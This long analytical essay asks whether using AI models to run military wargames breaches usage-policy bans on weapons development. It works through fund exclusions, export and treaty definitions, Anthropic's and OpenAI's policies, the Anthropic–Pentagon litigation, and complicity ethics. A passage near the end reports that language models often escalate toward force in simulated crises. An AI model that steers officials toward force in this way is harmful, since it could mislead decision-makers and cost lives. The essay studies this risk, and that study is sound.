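A Honeywell subsidiary maintained the instruments that recorded data from simulated nuclear detonations at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, including their repair, calibration, software and logistics. The council judged such testing essential both to developing new nuclear weapons and to keeping old ones working. Honeywell had not answered the fund's questions. The council recommended excluding the company because it presumed Honeywell was involved, a much lower standard of proof than a court would require.

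The simulation in this case was a physical test at a missile range, with instruments measuring its effects, not a wargame in which people decide how to fight. But the council also reasoned that a company can take part in developing a weapon by supplying measurements, without designing any part of it, and that reasoning does carry over. A computer model that calculated a warhead's effects for its designers would be a close parallel, but a crisis game that ended with a diplomat's threat would not.

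The council considered some involvement too distant to count. It excluded companies that maintain buildings and general infrastructure at warhead plants, and the handling and transport of nuclear weapons during a ship's maintenance, which it called "too remote from the actual development and production". Workers who transport the weapons touch them but fall outside the rule, while a technician who calibrates a sensor falls inside it. The council evidently cared more about whether the work helps to create a weapon or keep it working than about how near the workers are to it.

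As a starting point, the rule did not cover "dual-use" products, which have uses besides nuclear weapons. That would help the supplier of a general-purpose AI model more than the supplier of one adapted to warhead design. The Norwegian pension company KLP drew a similar line for tritium, a gas that boosts nuclear warheads and also lights up signs. In its *Decision to maintain the exclusion of Honeywell International Inc* (2018), KLP concluded that the dual-use exception did not apply to tritium from a joint venture that Honeywell part-owned, because the gas contained deuterium in a ratio meant only for military use.

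The Council on Ethics later stretched "development and production" in other ways. In its *Recommendation on the Exclusion of the companies The Babcock & Wilcox Co* (2012), the council counted extending the life of old warheads as equivalent to making new ones. It also recommended excluding Jacobs Engineering, which owned a third of the company running Britain's warhead establishment.

Honeywell's exclusion no longer depends on simulation. The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Fluor Corp. and Huntington Ingalls Industries Inc* (2016) found that the testing work seemed to have ceased but kept the company excluded because of the tritium. Honeywell had objected that nuclear weapons were a very small part of its business, but the council considered this irrelevant. The Norwegian government's *Observation and exclusion of companies* still lists Honeywell under the production of nuclear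 weapons. The rule may change, since a committee's report on the fund's guidelines will go to public consultation and then to parliament, according to the Council on Ethics' *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*.

The small-ship game is outside this rule because its missile is conventional. If the missile could carry only a nuclear warhead, the council would count it as a key component, and its developer would be off limits. It is unclear whether a company that only ran the game would be off limits too. The council never considered a company that helped decide what a weapon should do, and such a company would not fit its examples of testing or transport.

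### Why a company's own rule is a separate question

| Rule | What it does | Where the relevant work starts | The small-ship game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Requires a legal review | At study, which comes before development | Probably inside, as study of a method of warfare |
| Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions | Ban weapons and some help to others | "Develop" has no definition, and purpose matters | Outside, because the missile is conventional |
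| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Bans weapons and help to others | "Develop" has no definition | Outside, for the same reason |
| Export-control definition of development | Helps decide what needs a licence | At design research and design concepts | Probably just outside, until design work begins |
| ML21, software for operational scenarios | Controls exports of the software | When somebody designs software specially for this use | The navy's own software is inside, under a heading separate from development |
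| US Defense Department grant regulation | Sorts research from development | At work towards specific performance requirements or objectives | Probably outside, though a later game comparing missiles could be inside |
| Norwegian fund's nuclear weapons rule | Excludes companies from investment | At testing, including simulated detonations | Outside, because the missile is conventional |

None of these definitions automatically determines what a private company's own ban on weapons development means. The treaties bind states and apply to companies only through national laws. Export law binds companies directly, but a company can obey it by getting a licence and still break a stricter rule of its own or its supplier's. A usage policy that permits wargaming also doesn't remove the need for an export licence.

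The definitions have limits even within their own fields. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, a term has its special meaning only where it appears in quotation marks, and its dictionary meaning elsewhere. The Defense Department's definition applies only "in the context of 'research and development'", and the Treasury's has an exception for one paragraph of the same set of rules. Given these limits, there is little ground for applying one of the definitions to a contract that never mentions it.

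If a company's rule uses "development" without defining it, the word will normally take its ordinary meaning, read in light of the surrounding text and the rule's apparent purpose. The legal definitions can then serve as evidence of how specialists use the word, but they conflict. A customer could cite Article 36 to show that study is separate from development, and the company could cite export law to show that development includes design research. A company that prefers one of these meanings can state it in the rule.

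## What AI developers' rules forbid

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both forbid customers to develop weapons. Neither company defines "develop" or mentions wargames in its weapons rule, so customers have to work out whether the rule could apply to a game from its wording, and possibly from a single verb. The answer may also depend on who the customer is, because both companies agree separate terms with governments.

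### Anthropic's rule on weapons since 2024

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from that June, did not allow customers to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute" weapons, explosives or other systems designed to harm or kill people. It didn't mention developing or testing them. "Design" was the verb most likely to cover wargaming, but it is narrow, since an official who decides that a missile must fly 200 kilometres hasn't designed the missile. The rule's heading referred to the "exchange" of illegal or highly regulated weapons, which suggests that the rule was aimed at arms traffickers at least as much as at defence ministries.

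The next version took effect on 15 September 2025. Anthropic's own summary of the changes, *Usage policy update* (2025), covers cybersecurity, politics, law enforcement and consumer advice but not weapons. The press article *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* compared the old and new texts and found that the weapons rule had also changed. According to AIChief's *Anthropic Expands Safety Rules for Claude AI*, the new rule names high-yield explosives and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. These additions specify kinds of weapon rather than stages of work, so they matter little to a game about conventional ships.

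In October 2026 Anthropic announced a more thorough revision. Business Today reported that it would take effect on 12 November and that its weapons section explicitly covers the components that make weapons work, guidance and control software, and the arming of drones. That section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is now headed "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons" and gives six groups of examples, which the table shortens.

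| What the policy forbids | How a wargame could come within it |
|---|---|
| Developing, producing, modifying, designing or testing weapons, or other systems designed to deliver lethal or destructive force | Through "develop" or "test", if the game helps settle what a weapon will be like or how well it performs |
| Developing or operating software or components for testing or operating weapons, including targeting and fire control | Through the software, if the game runs on a simulation that engineers use to try out a weapon |
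| Arming drones or vehicles, or developing weapons delivery systems | Through "develop" again |
| Illegally acquiring, selling or transferring weapons, or evading controls on doing so | Hardly at all, because playing a game transfers no weapons |
| Designing, making, acquiring, operating, testing, deploying or planning the deployment of biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or explosive devices | Through "plan the deployment of", even if the weapon already exists |
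| Changing or testing biological or chemical agents to make them deadlier, more infectious or harder to detect | Only if players or their software work out how to alter an agent |

### The verbs that could reach a game

"Test" fits a wargame more easily than "develop" does, because developing a weapon suggests making something, while people often test a weapon in simulation before it exists. If a game pits two proposed missiles against the same convoy, its sponsor might well say that it tested both. On a narrower reading, testing a weapon means finding out whether it works, and a game usually assumes that it does. If the organisers tell the players that a missile flies 200 kilometres, the game tests a plan that relies on the missile but doesn't show whether the missile can fly that far.

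Anthropic's clause on software applies to anyone who develops or operates software for testing weapons, so an AI system that wrote code for a missile-guidance simulator could fall within it without having seen the missile's design. A campaign simulation is harder to classify, because people can use it to plan a convoy as well as to choose a missile. Unlike the Wassenaar munitions list, the clause doesn't mention software that models operational scenarios. This omission is some evidence that the clause doesn't cover such software, but weaker evidence than it would be in a munitions list, which is much longer than a usage policy.

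The same clause gives "targeting, fire control, or engagement" as examples of a weapon's functions. A wargame may simulate all of these, but an AI referee that decides whether a simulated missile hit a ship isn't operating a missile.

The phrase "plan the deployment of" could most easily apply to a game about existing forces. It could cover crisis games in which language models command nuclear arsenals, which a ban on development alone would not. Whether it does depends largely on what counts as a plan. No one will carry out the moves a model makes with an invented country's warheads, but when a military staff uses a game to decide where to station its own nuclear missiles, the result may be a first draft of the real plan.

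The phrase also covers "explosive or improvised explosive devices". This term seems to have a narrow meaning, because the surrounding words concern weapons of mass destruction, home-made bombs and their ingredients. The policy's first example covers weapons in general and would have been the obvious place to ban all planning with conventional weapons, but it doesn't mention planning. Taken literally, the term could include most shells, bombs and missiles, and Anthropic would then forbid its ordinary customers to plan almost any military operation.

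The weapons section doesn't mention wargames, but this doesn't amount to permission, because the section introduces its examples with "This includes" and so the list isn't complete. The section also never uses "facilitate" or "contribute to", although the policy forbids customers to facilitate human trafficking or contribute to tools for deceptive campaigns. This difference suggests that the weapons ban doesn't extend to indirect help. The policy's opening paragraph could support a broader reading, since it describes the policy's aim as preventing uses that "create or contribute to real-world harm". The more specific wording should usually count for more, but the opening paragraph carries some weight because the policy is meant to be read as a whole.

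Other sections of the rules matter less. Since 2024, Anthropic's surveillance rule has listed "battlefield management" as an example of tracking people without their consent. A game with imaginary units tracks nobody, but the rule could cover the same tool if a headquarters connected it to live data. Games also often use fake news reports and invented statements by politicians. The impersonation clause in the disinformation section allows clearly disclosed fiction, which should include a red force that openly plays a real president.

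### OpenAI's "development, procurement, or use"

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective from 29 October 2025, prohibited in a single line "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). *Usage policies* (2026) replaced that version on 20 November 2026 and kept the same words.

The word "procurement" covers work on requirements more clearly than "development" does. Suppose the navy in the small-ship example issues its requirement for a missile with a range of 200 kilometres, and an allied country already sells one. Nobody needs to develop anything, so a ban on development would not apply. But the requirement was an early step towards buying the missile, because the navy's buyers used it to know what to look for. Even when no suitable missile exists, the officials who write the requirement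 do no engineering, and their work is closer to specifying a purchase than to designing a product.

A customer could object that procurement means only the purchase, which begins when a government seeks bids or signs a contract. American budgets support this reading to some extent, since they fund procurement separately from research and development, and the military usually states its requirements before spending either kind of money. OpenAI also lists weapons between terrorism and illicit goods, under the heading "Protect people", so it may have had in mind somebody trying to obtain a gun. Still, the rule doesn't contain the word "illegal", and it expressly includes conventional weapons, the kind most navies buy.

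For weapons other than explosive devices and weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic's policy, by contrast, forbids acquisition only when it is illegal. The clause on acquisition therefore doesn't cover a ministry's lawful purchase of an ordinary missile. Under the published policies, a wargame that helps write a requirement is more likely to break OpenAI's rules than Anthropic's, even though Anthropic's text on weapons is many times longer.

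OpenAI's rule also forbids using its services *for* the listed purposes, so the customer's aim matters. If a university taught with the blockade scenario and a navy used it to choose a missile, only the navy's game would have weapons procurement as a purpose. The word "use" adds little for most wargames, because they only simulate strikes, but it could matter if a staff rehearsed an attack it intended to carry out.

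In the same list, OpenAI forbids use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval", which may matter more to military customers. The 2025 version already required approval for national security and intelligence work, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company policies. A navy's wargame would need approval under this rule even if it had nothing to do with acquiring weapons. It is less clear whether a university studying nuclear crises has a national security purpose.

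Before approving an exception, OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. The exception applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions, so a navy with approval for a training game couldn't assume that the approval also covered a game to help decide which ships to buy.

### Domain bans and activity bans

A domain ban forbids a whole field, such as military use, while an activity ban forbids specific acts, such as designing weapons. According to Sumability's *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes*, OpenAI's earlier policy had both, prohibiting "weapons development" and "military and warfare" purposes. The military ban would have excluded a navy's wargame, whatever the navy hoped to learn from it.

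OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, in a revision its changelog describes only as making the policy clearer and more specific to each service. Sumability reports that the revision also removed the ban on weapons development. The 2025 and 2026 policies both ban weapons development, so any gap was temporary. In describing its approach to national security, OpenAI cites helping DARPA protect critical networks as work that fits its mission, a collaboration that a strict ban on military purposes would have made awkward.

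Domain bans are easy to apply to a general staff but harder to apply to a historian, a peace researcher or a publisher of hobby games who writes about war. They can also have exceptions for particular users. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models forbids military and warfare applications and lists weapons development separately, but in November 2024 Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors, and later to some allied governments. The Pentagon could therefore use Llama to run a wargame that the military staff of a country without an exception could not, even with the same model and scenario.

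Google took a different approach in its 2018 AI principles, which covered what the company itself would build. It promised not to pursue weapons, or other technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people or directly facilitate injury, but said it would continue to work with militaries in areas such as training. A wargame used for teaching would have fitted that exception well. A game used to choose a missile would have been harder to classify, because its principal purpose could be seen as either informing a decision or helping to cause injury. In February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue, so the principles no longer contain a specific weapons ban that could apply to such a game. They rely instead on broader commitments, including human oversight and respect for international law.

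The prohibitions in Anthropic's latest policy "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business", provided the customer obeys the rest of the policy. ConductAtlas lists this among the changes of October 2026. A missile manufacturer may therefore use Claude for its payroll, and a military customer doesn't break the rules merely by being military. But this doesn't exempt a wargaming company whose game is part of designing a weapon.

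An activity ban of this kind lets a developer serve defence ministries without helping them make weapons. But somebody has to separate weapons work from other work inside the same organisation, and often inside the same project. A domain ban avoids that task because the developer doesn't serve defence ministries at all.

### What governments may do under their own terms

A reader can't tell from published policies what a particular ministry may do, because Anthropic reserves the right to adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (16 March 2026) gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example, but keeps other restrictions, including those on "the design or use of weapons". The exceptions apply only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a level in the company's scheme for matching safeguards to the dangers a model poses.

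The Pentagon's terms were looser than this page suggests. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms in January 2026 let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

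The clearest sign that Anthropic accepts work resembling wargaming is a statement by its chief executive. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists "modeling and simulation" and "operational planning" among the purposes for which American national security agencies were using Claude. Many wargames would fit under one of these headings. But "modeling and simulation" could equally cover a supply network or a missile's flight, so the list doesn't show that Anthropic approves of every simulation. The list also describes use by government customers, whose terms differ from those for the public, and it predates the current policy by more than eight months.

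Amodei also said that Anthropic had proposed working with the Department on research and development to make fully autonomous weapons more reliable. Improving a weapon's reliability would normally count as helping to develop it, which the public rule forbids. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic also said it supported all lawful national security uses except mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Taken literally, that would include the lawful design of other weapons. Anthropic therefore seems to have been willing to relax its ban on weapons development for the Pentagon, but not for ordinary customers. However, its help page on exceptions, published a few weeks later, still presents the ban on designing weapons as fixed for governments too.

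OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department of War on 28 February 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines. The Department may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The published contract language begins by permitting the Department to "use the AI System for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols.

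None of the three red lines concerns developing or buying weapons, and the published language doesn't repeat the usage policy's ban on either. A Pentagon wargame about which missile to buy would presumably be a lawful purpose. The contract's limit on autonomous weapons is also narrower than the red line, because it bars the system from directing such weapons independently only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI also relies on other safeguards, including its own safety software, cloud-only access, and company engineers with security clearances.

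The Intercept (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had released only "snippets" of the deal, so outsiders can't fully check this reading. The rest of the contract could contain a clause on weapons development. OpenAI did publish an addition on 2 March that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data.

In July OpenAI published general principles for such partnerships. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says they also apply to the company's existing work with the Department. Under the principles, OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgement, and attempts to evade the law or oversight. It doesn't categorically exclude offensive operations or targeting, but it promises closer scrutiny of systems that perform critical targeting functions. Weapons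 development is not among the uses it refuses.

OpenAI expects these principles to become clearer as it applies them, as happens with case law. Its decisions could eventually settle how it treats wargames about future weapons. But the company commits only to sharing the precedents internally and announcing any resulting changes to the principles, so a wargame designer outside OpenAI might never learn how it ruled on a similar game.

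### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known conflict over these terms was about surveillance and autonomous weapons. In autumn 2025 the Department wanted to offer Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

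Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human control. It also said that AI could assemble legally purchased data into detailed pictures of people's lives, in ways the law had not anticipated. The Department held that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use its tools within the law. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a post in which Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued for the government that the military "needs full access" to models built into its sensitive systems.

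On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He made the formal determination on 3 March. Such a designation lets the Defense Department exclude a company from its contracts and bar other contractors from using it as a supplier. Because Hegseth acted under two laws, Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

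The courts reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, but confirmed that the Department could choose another supplier. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this law as applying even if the supplier has no hostile intentions. The majority found it reasonable for the Department to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

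The two sides also disagree about some facts. Steptoe says the appeals court relied partly on evidence that Anthropic had claimed a potential military operation would breach its terms. Amodei had said in February that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request a week later, arguing that the ruling would discourage developers from setting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing because it saw no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to the request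 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026) reproduces an April order in which the appeals court traces the designation to Anthropic's refusal to authorise "mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare". Neither disputed restriction concerned wargames or the design of ordinary weapons, so the case is a poor guide to what "develop" means in a usage policy.

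Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that federal contractors relying on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption unless the company wins. A contractor whose Pentagon wargame runs on Claude might therefore have to replace the model, even if Anthropic's rules allow the game.

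## Arguments over whether shaping a requirement is developing a weapon

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI defines "develop", so people can reasonably disagree about whether an AI system that plays the blockading fleet in the small-ship game is helping to develop the navy's 200-kilometre missile. No participant has designed anything, but a different game could have led the navy to ask for a different missile.

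### The case for inclusion

The argument that a ban covers such a game has three premises:

1. A ban on developing weapons covers the process that brings a new weapon about.
2. That process begins when somebody specifies the need the weapon must meet.
3. Some wargames specify that need, at least in part.

If all three are true, the ban covers help with those games, though not with games that only teach officers or rehearse existing plans.

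The purpose of a ban supports the first premise. A developer that doesn't want its models to help create new weapons achieves little if they refuse to design a missile but help decide what it should do. But "the process that brings a new weapon about" is ambiguous. If it means everything the weapon needed in order to exist, the ban also covers the parliamentary debate that funded the missile, and perhaps the forecast of the tax revenue. To avoid this, a defender of the argument has to limit the process to work directed at the weapon, and then explain why that includes specifying a need but not voting for the money.

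One explanation is that a requirement states a property of the weapon, while a budget usually states only a sum. A required range of 200 kilometres rules out every missile that can fly only 150, but a vote to spend $2 billion on coastal defence doesn't rule out any missile. By the same test, an intelligence report on the blockade isn't weapons development, because it describes the enemy rather than the missile. Some budget debates would still fall under the ban. For example, if a legislature funded the missile only on condition that it reached a minimum range, an AI system that helped a legislator choose that range would be helping to develop the missile. A defender can accept this awkward result, because a ban on an activity applies to anyone who does it, whatever office they hold.

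Opponents can also attack the third premise, because a game's influence is usually diffuse. Pentagon officials told GAO that they struggle to trace any policy outcome to a single game. This is a good reason to doubt that most games specify a need, but it doesn't apply to the small-ship game, where the players' choice of hiding place set the missile's range. Diffuse influence also doesn't distinguish wargaming from development, since hundreds of engineers may work on a missile and few could point to a feature that exists only because of them.

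Another objection is that somebody else would have supplied the analysis. If the navy had a 90 per cent chance of getting an equivalent study elsewhere, the AI system's help raised the chance of a study by only ten percentage points. But an engineer could make the same argument, and designing a missile is still development when other engineers are available. The objection may show that a ban achieves little, but not that the ban does not cover the game. It is also less plausible when the navy wants hundreds of games, because human teams could not play that many in time.

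### The case for exclusion

The opposing argument defines development more narrowly, as producing the technical content of a weapon's design, such as drawings, materials and guidance code. A wargame produces judgements about how people would use a weapon and what would happen if they did. On this definition, those judgements are not technical content, so running a wargame is not development, even if a navy later acts on what it learned.

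One objection is that a performance threshold such as "at least 200 kilometres" is technical content, because engineers will test the finished missile against it. A defender can reply that a threshold rules out some designs without supplying one. One company might reach 200 kilometres with a small jet engine and another with a large rocket motor, and the game helps neither of them build it. This reply works for a single number but weakens as more are added, because a specification that fixes the range, speed, weight, warhead and length leaves the designer far fewer choices. A finding that "longer range would help" contributes almost nothing to a design. But if analysts repeat the game with ranges of 100, 120, 140 kilometres and so on to find where the small ships begin to win, they are producing part of a specification.

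Another objection is that whoever sets the threshold takes part in the design, because designers work to it. But designers also work to the depth of the harbour and the strength of the crane that loads the missiles, and nobody would say that the harbour's surveyor developed a missile. The comparison is imperfect because the navy wrote the threshold only for the missile, while the harbour would be just as deep without one. It therefore matters more whether somebody produced the information for the designers than whether they rely on it.

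The definition of development in this argument also seems too narrow. An officer at a test range who reports that a prototype missile missed three targets out of ten is judging outcomes and adds nothing to the design. Yet the Pentagon's grant regulation counts testing and evaluation as development, and most people would agree. A defender could answer that the officer is observing a real missile, whereas the organisers of a wargame tell the players how the missile performs. That answer applies to most wargames, but not to one in which a detailed simulation works out the missile's performance from its proposed design.

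The exclusion argument is therefore convincing for most games, but weak for one whose sponsor wants a number to put in a specification.

### Forge's case against weapons research

The Australian philosopher John Forge has written extensively about what counts as working on weapons and whether it is ever right. He defines weapons research as work that aims to produce the design of a new or improved weapon, or of related things needed to use it, such as platforms. *The Morality of weapons research* describes this as the engineer's job. For Forge, a design is a set of instructions that lets other people make the thing. A requirement that a missile have a range of 200 kilometres doesn't tell anyone how to make one, so his definition seems to support excluding the shaping of requirements from weapons research.

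But Forge also considers the context of the work and what the worker could foresee. Forge counts taking a rifle apart out of curiosity as weapons research if the person should have foreseen that someone else would use the results to recreate its design. An analyst who knows that her range figure will go straight into a specification is in a somewhat similar position, though she supplies one condition that a design must meet, while the person with the rifle recovers a complete design.

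Forge argues that harming people, or providing the means to harm them, is justified only if it prevents at least as much harm. In Galliott and Forge's *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), he accepts that Soviet factories were justified in supplying tanks to fight the German invasion. He argues that designing a weapon is different because others can reproduce the design at other times and places. Tanks of the same design helped suppress the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian revolution of 1956. Forge concludes that people should not design weapons, because they can never have good reason to believe that every use of their work will be justified.

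This reasoning gives Forge less cause to object to a requirement than to a design. The 200-kilometre figure depends on one navy's coastline and one enemy's position, so it would be of little use to a government elsewhere. But any country with a suitable coast could copy the concept of hiding missile ships in inlets. By Forge's reasoning, then, the concept may be more troubling than the requirement, even though it is the part of the game that sounds least like weapons development.

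Jai Galliott, who works on military ethics at the University of New South Wales, thinks Forge asks too much. He points out that cars also kill people, yet governments regulate their design rather than prohibit it. Forge replies that designers are always responsible for an artefact's primary purpose, which is what they design it to do. A truck's primary purpose is to carry goods, so its designer isn't responsible when a terrorist drives it into a crowd. He says weapons are the only artefacts whose primary purpose is to kill. This answers the objection about cars, and it would also help defend the makers of a general-purpose language model, though less so if a company adapted its model specially for choosing missiles.

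Galliott also objects that Forge's account doesn't allow for degrees of responsibility, even though large groups design modern weapons. Forge answers that responsibility does not come in degrees but blame does. For wargames, this means an analyst and an engineer could both be responsible for providing a means to harm but deserve very different amounts of blame. Forge doesn't say in the debate how to divide the blame between them, but complicity theorists have tried to.

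### Contribution, knowledge and purpose

Complicity means involvement in a wrong that somebody else commits. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* quotes Christopher Kutz's Complicity Principle, under which people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally join, "independently of the actual difference" they make. If Kutz is right, analysts cannot defend running a wargame by saying that others would have run the same one.

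Two of Kutz's examples concern military work. In one, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Kutz considers him complicit, even if he dislikes the company's aims, because he keeps working with it. In the other, Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz thinks this excuse fails because her work makes sense only as part of the Department's larger project.

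Pauer-Studer agrees that the excuse fails but objects to Kutz's explanation, which relies on the psychological strain of believing it, because some people deceive themselves without any strain. She asks instead whether a person's description of their job is coherent given the standards that define their professional role. An analyst whose post exists to provide evidence for missile requirements could not coherently claim that she only runs games, but a lecturer could, even if a navy later happened to cite her teaching game.

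John Gardner takes the opposite view of causation in *Complicity and causality*, arguing that nobody can be complicit in a wrong without making a difference to it. On his view, it matters a great deal whether the game changed the requirement. If the sponsor had already chosen the missile and wanted a game only for show, the analyst might not be complicit in that choice. She could still have made a difference to something else, such as whether parliament believed the navy.

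Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin stand between these positions. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they define complicity as a secondary contribution that causes, or could have caused, someone else's wrongdoing, and they don't require the contributor to share the wrongdoer's purpose. According to *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, a medical ethics article that applies their theory, the contribution must be neither involuntary nor accidental, and the contributor must know, or be culpable for not knowing, that they are contributing and what is wrong with the larger project.

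Their theory addresses the objection that others would have done the work. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, gives the example of a back-up assassin who never needs to fire. His contribution is "potentially essential" because the murder would have depended on him if the first assassin had missed. A replaceable analyst's work could count in a similar way, since it would have been necessary if the alternative study had not gone ahead.

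The summary sets out their account of blame as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness is how wrong the principal's act is. Responsibility combines how voluntarily the contributor acted with how much they knew. Suppose a navy is developing a missile to deliver nerve agent. This is clearly wrong, so badness is 1. Everyone involved acts freely and knows the aim, so responsibility is also 1. The other values are invented.

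| Person or company | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who designs the missile | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Analyst who runs the requirements game | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Company that knowingly supplies the AI model | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The analyst contributes a quarter as much as the engineer but receives more than half as much blame, because she wants the same result. If the company did not know about the missile and could not reasonably have found out, its responsibility, and therefore its blame, would be zero. The numbers have no natural unit, so the formula is useful mainly for seeing which considerations multiply and which add.

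Under the formula, the engineer would score 0.5 for sharing the missile's purpose even if the missile were a justified defence of the island and its badness were zero. The second half of the formula makes sense only if "shared purpose" means sharing a wrongful one. More generally, complicity requires that someone else does wrong. These theories can help rank the people who contribute to a bad weapon, but they can't establish that a game is development, because a person may help to develop a weapon without being to blame for anything. A company writing a ban can use them to choose conditions, such as that the customer knows the game will inform a requirement or runs it for that purpose.

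The same summary suggests another distinction that would be useful in such a ban, between contributing to a wrong and participating fully in it. It treats a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm as a contributor to later abuses, perhaps a blameless one, and consultants who customise and install a biometric database for an oppressive regime as full participants. An AI developer selling general access to a model is closer to the researcher, while staff who spend months fitting a red force to a navy's missile study are closer to the consultants.

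### Where MIT drew the line

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had to decide in 1969 how much military work a university should do. Time's *Universities* reported that the Pentagon had given MIT $108 million the year before, more than it gave any other American university. Most of that money went to two off-campus laboratories. The Instrumentation Laboratory had designed a guidance system for the multiple warheads of the Navy's Poseidon missile, and the Lincoln Laboratory had built a radar that could detect Viet Cong fighters under jungle foliage.

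MIT's president set up a panel to review the laboratories and, according to an archival record from the American Institute of Physics, consider what they meant for MIT's duties to education and research and for its "service to the nation". The panel recommended adding civilian research, reducing secret work and refusing projects that involved "the actual development of a prototype weapons system", except in a grave national emergency. It also proposed a standing committee of faculty, students and laboratory staff to advise on individual projects. The faculty voted 450 to 11 to try this.

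The words "actual" and "prototype" meant that the rule applied only late in a weapon's development. It would have allowed the small-ship game and any study of how far a missile should fly. The foliage radar is harder to classify because it finds people without harming them, and the committee would have had to decide whether it was part of a weapons system. MIT combined a fairly narrow rule with people who could judge the doubtful cases. An AI company could copy this approach more easily for a few government contracts than for millions of users.

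The panel could satisfy only some of the critics because the critics wanted different things. Radical students wanted no research aimed at killing people. Moderates objected to secrecy and to military projects drawing talent away from problems such as housing and pollution. When MIT considered handing the laboratories to business or the government, Time noted that this might please the moderates but not the radicals, who wanted the war research to end no matter who ran it. In 1973, MIT separated from the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then called the Draper Laboratory, but kept Lincoln. Draper went on designing missile guidance. Similarly, an AI developer's ban keeps that developer out of the work but does not necessarily stop the work.

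Project Cambridge, which began at about the same time, was closer to wargaming. Social scientists and computer specialists at MIT and Harvard planned to use Pentagon money to build computer tools for analysing data about human behaviour. Protesters feared that the military would use the tools against insurgencies abroad. Supporters replied that these were general research tools that any scholar could use. Harvard declined to take part as an institution, although some of its professors joined. A rule about prototypes could not help settle this dispute, because the project involved no weapon. The protesters objected to helping with war in general, and only something like a domain ban would have met their demand.

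### Limits that don't depend on the word "development"

A separate argument for restricting AI in wargames is based on the risk of escalation. Language models have often escalated in simulated crises, and officials may treat a model's moves or advice as a guide to a real crisis. If the model tends to choose or recommend force, officials may become more willing to use force, and a mistake about war can kill many people. On this argument, developers and defence ministries should limit the use of such models in wargames, whether or not the games count as weapons development.

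Some models escalate much less than others, and small changes to a prompt can alter the results, so the evidence doesn't show that every model leans towards force. But that variation supports a limited restriction requiring a ministry to test the exact model and prompt it intends to use, because it can't rely on tests of a different model.

Defenders of AI wargames can point out that human players are biased too, and that a human official still makes the final decision. But human players differ from one another, while every copy of a model may share the same fault. The official's final say helps only if they can recognise bad advice, and nobody has shown how reliably officials do so in a crisis. A better objection is that a very aggressive red force can help a navy find its own weaknesses, so the restriction should apply to how people use the result.

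This argument applies equally to a game that only rehearses the use of a missile the navy already owns. It would no longer be persuasive if an AI system's judgement proved as good as that of the best human experts, but the case for inclusion would not change.

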